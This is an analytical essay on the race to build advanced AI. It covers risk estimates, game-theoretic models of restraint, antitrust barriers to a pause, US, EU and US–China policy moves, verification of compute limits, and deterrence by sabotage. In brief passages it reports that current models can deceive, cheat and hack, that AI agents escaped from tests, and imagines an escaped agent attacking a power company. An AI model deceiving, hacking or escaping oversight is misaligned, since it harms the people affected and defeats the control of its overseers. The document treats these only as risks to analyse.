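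In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method called a Delphi study. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. On average, they gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. They lowered that to 7 per cent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

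This seems to show that experts think modest measures could make racing much less dangerous, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also define catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and a race could cause a loss that large without anybody losing control of an AI system.

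Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave about a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 0.4 per cent. Superforecasters usually forecast more accurately, but they have made some of the largest errors about AI progress, so it isn't obvious which group to trust.

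When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In a message supporting Coxon, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Both men knew Anthropic's work from the inside. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger's statement could have embarrassed his employer shortly before it sold shares to the public, so they were probably sincere. But Hubinger presented the number as a personal view and did not explain how he reached it. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so we should expect alignment researchers to give high estimates.

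A more basic weakness of all these numbers is that nobody has a track record of predicting whether people will lose control of an AGI. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can count how often it rained, but we cannot tell whether someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent is a better judge than someone who says 1 per cent. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people consider the danger serious, but poor evidence of how large it is.

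Even an accurate estimate of the risk might not stop a race. Hubinger's 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 per cent a year. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the two firms would gain by slowing down only if the risk reached 3 per cent a year.

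## Is it safer to win the race than to hold back?

People can take the risk of losing control seriously and still want their own country to speed up. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be safer for a careful developer to get there first. They may also fear a rival's victory almost as much as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Bessent put this view briefly when he said America can't pause because China won't. A fuller version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because it holds that the leader can use its lead to work on safety.

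### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case for winning in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals, and he wanted the United States to compete hard to stay ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader can "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. A country that is ten months ahead can stop for eight months to study a worrying model and still finish first. Aschenbrenner hoped that America would also use its strength to set up international safety rules.

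His argument fits the result by Armstrong and colleagues that a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. An American pause that let China catch up could therefore increase the risk.

The two countries might avoid that by slowing down together, but Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for ever. It would be tempted to break the treaty, and would expect its rival to be tempted too.

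Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Amodei similarly argued in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should use AI for "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Anyone who expects a Chinese victory to mean lasting dictatorship can reasonably accept some risk of disaster to prevent it.

Pachocki's best argument for speed was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Suppose an attacker's model finds 60 exploitable flaws in a bank's software, and the bank's slightly older model finds and repairs 50 of them. The attacker needs only one of the ten that remain, so a small gap in capability can leave a defender exposed. But this is a reason to keep up with attackers, which takes much less than a decisive advantage. Chinese officials who worry about American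 models can use the same argument to justify hurrying.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether speed makes conflict more likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. States misjudge each other most when they can't tell what a rival's technology can do. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so Kreps thinks a long wait for AGI would give governments more time to make a dangerous mistake. Once they had AGI, they could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and shared forecasts might stop them from misreading each other.

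Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. Governments would at least have to see their rivals' test results and the scale of their training, and Kreps concedes that a country that opened up alone might be at a disadvantage. A race for a decisive advantage gives every country a reason to hide its progress. Kreps expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it arrives much sooner, the uncertain period will be short even if no one speeds up.

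### Can a country keep its lead?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in trying to win the race. A rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the resulting AGI.

Even a country with a clear lead could be overtaken, because rivals can steal technology they can't yet build. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could test a copy in 1949, four years after the original. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product and could use it immediately, given enough computers.

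*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would protect them against a determined attack by a powerful state. Companies have had time to improve since then, but Anthropic still thought in 2026 that level five might be beyond any single company. More secrecy would also have drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that strict surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few secure places would make it easier to attack.

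Racing can also shorten a lead without any theft. Suppose China is six months behind at the present pace. If both countries double their speed, China will reach each point only three months after the United States. The United States will still be ahead, but it will have half as long to study a problem before China catches up. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works only if the United States speeds up much more than China does.

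### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

History gives little reason to expect the leader in a race to slow down once it is ahead, since fear of the future can make it want a larger lead. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The project carried on at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave on grounds of conscience. The war with Japan gave the others another reason to continue, so this is imperfect evidence. But the United States also kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap was in its own favour.

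Rendall and colleagues doubt that today's American government would behave differently. Aschenbrenner assumed it would care about safety once it was ahead, but they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence on the other side, because it was longer than the company's estimated lead and so risked more than Aschenbrenner's plan would require. But Anthropic is only one company and was under public pressure, and a government that had told its voters they were in a race for survival would find it harder to stop.

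Even a leader willing to stop would need to know when to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous to develop further. These tests are useful only if the developer can act on the results. A country that races makes it harder for itself to stop, so it benefits less from the research that was supposed to make racing safe.

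### What would a decisive advantage lead to?

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and argue that this makes racing a mistake. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to prevent it from retaliating, for instance by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to act first. It might hack the leading country's data centres or bomb them with conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay small.

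In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- **Its rivals have not understood what is at stake.** But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **Its rivals can't tell how far it has got.** This is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- **Its rivals expect to win.** That requires a race so close that neither side has time left for safety.

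If rivals can steal the leader's results through espionage, the leader loses its lead, but securing those results gives rivals more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and a government seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The race also adds to the tension over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

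The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could disarm a nuclear power. Nobody could properly test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race gains less than Aschenbrenner thought. But a government might still attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed.

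AI may also improve too steadily for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being first would matter little unless the leader was far ahead. An intelligence explosion could create such a gap quickly.

Katzke and Futerman's best argument is based on that possibility. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to copy it or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. But people are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on the old system may fail on the new one before anyone can replace them. So the more a country could gain by winning, the more likely it is to lose control of the system it builds. This is a strong reply to people who expect an explosion and want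 to race towards it, but a weaker one to people who only want to prevent a rival from gaining a moderate military lead.

Winning could also harm the winner's own political system. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of an American AGI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A country that raced to protect democracy would have built the AGI quickly and in secret, without asking its voters.

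### A game between two states

Whether a state should hold back depends partly on what its rival does. In an example with illustrative numbers, each of two states values winning at 1, a rival's win at 0.4 and a loss of control at 0. They have even odds of winning if both race or both hold back, but a state that races alone always wins. States that hold back still build AGI, but carefully enough to keep the risk of losing control at 5 per cent. If both hold back, each has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.665.

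The table compares two opinions about how risky racing is.

| What each state can expect | Racing is fairly risky | Racing is very risky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if one state races | 20% | 40% |
| Risk if both race | 30% | 50% |
| Payoff if both hold back | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Payoff for racing alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Payoff if both race | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Payoff for holding back while the rival races | 0.32 | 0.24 |

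If racing is fairly risky, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.80 rather than 0.665 if the rival holds back, and 0.49 rather than 0.32 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.49, though both would prefer the 0.665 they would get if both held back. If racing is very risky, they face a stag hunt, in which each does better by doing what its rival does. A state gets 0.665 by holding back with its rival but only 0.60 by racing alone, and 0.35 by racing against its rival but only 0.24 by holding back alone.

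In the second case, a state should hold back only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the risks were 60 and 70 per cent, being 16 per cent sure would be enough. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the more both sides have to lose from a race, the less perfect the checks on a treaty need to be.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of racing alone passes 33.5 per cent. The risk when both race does not affect that threshold, so showing that a two-sided race would be terrible is not enough to make restraint stable. For example, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma when they lower the value of a race between two states from 2 to 1. It becomes a stag hunt only when they also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They chose these numbers to show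 an order of preference and did not derive them from evidence.

In this game, the case for holding back depends on how much more dangerous racing is. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy us however carefully we build it therefore has no more reason to hold back than someone who thinks it is perfectly safe.

### What other models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), found that the race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, the first country to build AGI receives A, the second receives B, and both lose c if either accelerated. A careful country has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Otherwise, mutual caution can last.

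If A is 1, B is 0.4, and a careful country is certain to lose, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the shared cost is above 0.3. If the careful country wins a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 0.15. So restraint is easier when haste gives a country only a modest advantage.

In a second version of the model, countries choose again each round and earn money from ordinary AI along the way. As long as AGI seems distant, those earnings can outweigh the temptation to accelerate. When AGI seems likely to arrive in the next round, they no longer do, so an agreement could break down just when the two countries need it most. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

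Hunter Ash, who does not support the AI safety movement, argued that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using, because building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country whose rival secretly built an aligned superintelligence could not retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

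*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that this holds only if the harm of doom is no greater than the benefit of winning. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, so each state weighs racing alone against the status quo. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. How much a state fears a rival's victory doesn't affect that threshold, because nobody wins while both refrain. That fear does affect the threshold in the two-state example above, because the cautious states are still competing. Bitter enemies would therefore find a complete halt easier to sustain than an agreement to build AGI carefully, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.

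In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also consider which state is ahead. They assume a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the winner raced and no risk if it paused. If the states care only about winning and avoiding loss of control, and neither is ahead, their formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state has a clear lead, the threshold for the other rises to about 3.6, because racing greatly improves the trailing state's chance of winning but adds little danger, since it still seldom wins.

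In that situation, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a developer room to be cautious. But when the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6, the follower races while the leader pauses, which gives the follower a chance to win.

### How large does each side think the risk is?

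These models have different rules, but they all imply that whether to race depends on how large each side believes the risk is. The decision also depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with a rival's victory. In the two-state example, small changes to those values change the threshold a lot.

| Value of a rival's win | Value of losing control | Restraint is stable if the risk of racing alone is above |
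|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 33.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | −1 | 19% |
| 0.4 | −9 | 8% |

Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests he belongs near the top of this table, where only a risk above one half would justify restraint. For someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any defeat, Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent might be enough to justify it. These two people could disagree about whether to race even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

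A race can start if just one government prefers to race whatever its rival does. Suppose American leaders think racing is fairly risky and Chinese leaders think it is very risky. The Americans race whatever China does, and China's best reply is to race as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way, but acknowledge that real countries may not. Their conclusion that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the danger therefore matters more than either of their two games.

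Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' fear of losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The polls also measure public opinion, which may differ from what a president would do in a crisis.

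A country can make losing less frightening even if it can't change its rival's beliefs. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens, rather than trying to win or slow the race. It could, for example, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the two-state example, suppose such defences raised the value of a rival's win to each state from 0.4 to 0.6. The risk needed to make restraint stable would fall from 33.5 to 24 per cent. If racing were very risky, each state would need to be only 20 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 63 per cent.

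## Can the race be slowed?

A developer that stops alone mostly gives up its place to a rival. Slowing the race therefore requires restraining several competitors at once, through an agreement between companies, a national law or a treaty or other deal between states. People tried all of these in 2026. By early December, their efforts had produced considerable agreement in principle, but no binding limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

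### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools to deliberately slow this progress. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

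Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed the statement, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Support was uneven, and Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. A count reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind.

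Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. That is probably true, but it makes the signatures much weaker evidence of support for having a slowdown than of support for preparing one.

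Other critics accused the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The criticism has some merit, because a slowdown that bound everyone equally would preserve the present ranking, with Anthropic at the top. But Musk, whose company xAI is not at the top, also wrote "Dario is right" when Amodei called for slower development in September. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, says that every signatory he knows is sincere. Sincere people can still favour rules that suit their employer, so it is more useful to ask which companies a rule would burden. Mandatory tests for the most capable models would first burden the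 companies asking for them, while restrictions on freely downloadable models would burden their cheaper competitors.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists two more complaints, that the signatories are naive about China and that they want the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The first is unfair, because the statement asks for an international effort. The second is harder to answer. In September, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government or be suspected of "another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies had taken steps to pause training after the summer's security incidents, and Anthropic later delayed a model by six weeks, so a company can stop alone for a while. But no company can find out on its own whether a Chinese data centre has stopped too.

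### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps to begin slowing the race. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

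Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to the charge that he changed his mind when it suited him, but it implies that extra time is worth little unless developers use it for research.

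*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Altman promised to match the first step. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, who were to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evaluators can tell the public whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't make it slow down. For that, the companies would have to agree on a speed, which may be illegal.

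### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, such as a promise between oil companies to pump less. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court would see a joint pause as very similar, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

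Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but little stops a rival from carrying on. A contract with inspections and penalties would hold the companies to the pause, but it would also give a plaintiff the evidence of an agreement. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, which is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

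A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In the 1970s an association of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on the public. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

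On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Saying publicly that slower progress would be good is very different from promising to slow down by a set amount, so the suit may well fail. Even so, it gives executives a reason to avoid discussing details with each other, and any agreement would have to start with those discussions.

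Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals talk about safety. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators were already trying to pass an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies could sincerely want both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law. But the two requests are compatible, since a company that wants a law may also want permission to coordinate until it passes.

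Most of the antitrust experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead agrees that guidance would help, but thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses set thresholds. An American exemption would not protect developers under European law. Constantin explains that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since introduced comparable protection only for sustainability standards.

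### What a government can order

A law would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. It would also stop a careless company from profiting from the others' restraint, at least within one country.

The American government has already shown it can act quickly. In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan writes that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not limit what the companies could train. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the administration had also drawn up a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not say what it contained.

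The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban that applies only to superintelligence comes too late, but the earlier a ban applies, the greater the number of useful systems it forbids. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

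Anthropic's own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October, was much milder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June Amodei had called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but the draft would make that power very hard to use. A regulator whose evidence was as ambiguous as the results of Anthropic's biology tests would lose in court, and the model would go on sale.

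The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough". In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on this and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Amodei's essay also proposes the waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, but it is only an outline.

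Congress could hardly pass a strict law against President Trump's wishes, which have been hard to read. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump called it only "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Trump seems willing to accept promises and talks, but not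 anything that might endanger the United States' lead.

The European Union has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' turnover, so a company that expects to lose its lead if it delays by a month might prefer to pay. Losing access to European customers would hurt it much more. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, in which case it would not cover such tests. The Act was also written to make models safe enough to sell, and it does not limit how fast developers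 may build them.

### What states have agreed

In May 2026 President Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (quoted in Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Neither government published details.

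A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful even if it doesn't slow the race. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. The Cold War shows both the value of such a channel and its limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The United States did most of its missile buildup between those years.

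Other countries have made broader appeals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. It is too early to judge that appeal, but he cannot require any country to respond.

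Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls that deny it advanced chips. This makes sense from the American side, because a longer lead gives American companies more room to slow down. Chinese officials may see it as a request to accept permanent second place. To persuade them, the United States would have to offer something they want, and each side would need a way to tell whether the other was cheating.

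### Could anyone check?

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026). For example, two states might agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days if they worked at 40 per cent of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw some 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes.

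A state would struggle to hide a building like that from satellites and spies. The chips are also traceable at first, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip when it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. But they would miss chips that a country made secretly or smuggled in. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range would be enough for several forbidden runs.

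Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know how the chips are being used, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that every chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was working on, in a form that its owner could not alter. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips. The owner would then have to explain how it had trained each of those models, and the inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check the explanation.

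Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If an owner of 100,000 chips secretly used 1 per cent of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those used. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a snapshot contains the weights that every developer wants to protect. The inspectors would have to work with equipment that both sides trusted and neither could use for spying.

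Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers does. But reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, consists largely of having a model generate answers and scoring them, so from outside it looks a lot like ordinary use.

Better algorithms weaken all of these checks over time because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table applies that rate, and a rate twice as fast, to the run of 29,000 chips.

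| Time after the agreement | Chips needed if the requirement halves every 8 months | Chips needed if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 2 years | 3,600 | 450 |
| 3 years | 1,300 | 60 |

In the faster case, a training run that once needed its own power supply would fit in an ordinary server room after three years. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to inspect more and more places that have nothing to do with frontier AI. They could also try to restrict research on algorithms, although a new algorithm may be a few pages of text, which satellites can't detect.

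An agreement would still have some use. The same algorithms would also help anyone with a large data centre, so while a cheater with 60 chips would match the old frontier, honest states could build better models for defence. An agreement that held for two or three years would also give the extra time Amodei hopes for. It would be much less useful if the model at the limit was already dangerous, because then more and more people could build one.

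Some rules can only be checked from inside a company. Satellite images and chip counts could not show whether a company had let its newest model help design the next one before the waiting period ended. Inspectors would have to examine the company's records and talk to its staff, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Rival countries have accepted inspectors on their territory before. From 1988, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. But they were counting missiles, which did not require reading the engineers' notes.

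### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states may be able to restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to build a superintelligence to dominate its rivals would have the project sabotaged by them. The rivals might first hack the project to spoil its training runs and, if that failed, attack its power stations or data centres. A state that expected sabotage would gain nothing by starting such a project. To make the threat safer, the paper recommends that states say in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

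The proposal's advantage is that it doesn't require states to trust each other, because they already spy on each other and each would be acting in its own interest. Its weakness is that they would have to act on uncertain evidence. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for superintelligence looks like any other large computing project until late in the process. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If a state watched 20 large foreign data centres and its analysts wrongly raised the alarm about 5 per cent of them each year, it would face one false alarm a year on average. It could ignore the alarms, and its threat would deter nobody, or it could act on them and attack a nuclear power by mistake.

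An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails for another reason. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can win a nuclear war, but the first state to have AGI might win outright. Each side would therefore be tempted to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other finished its own. This objection depends on the winner gaining an almost total advantage, which seems less likely given James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power.

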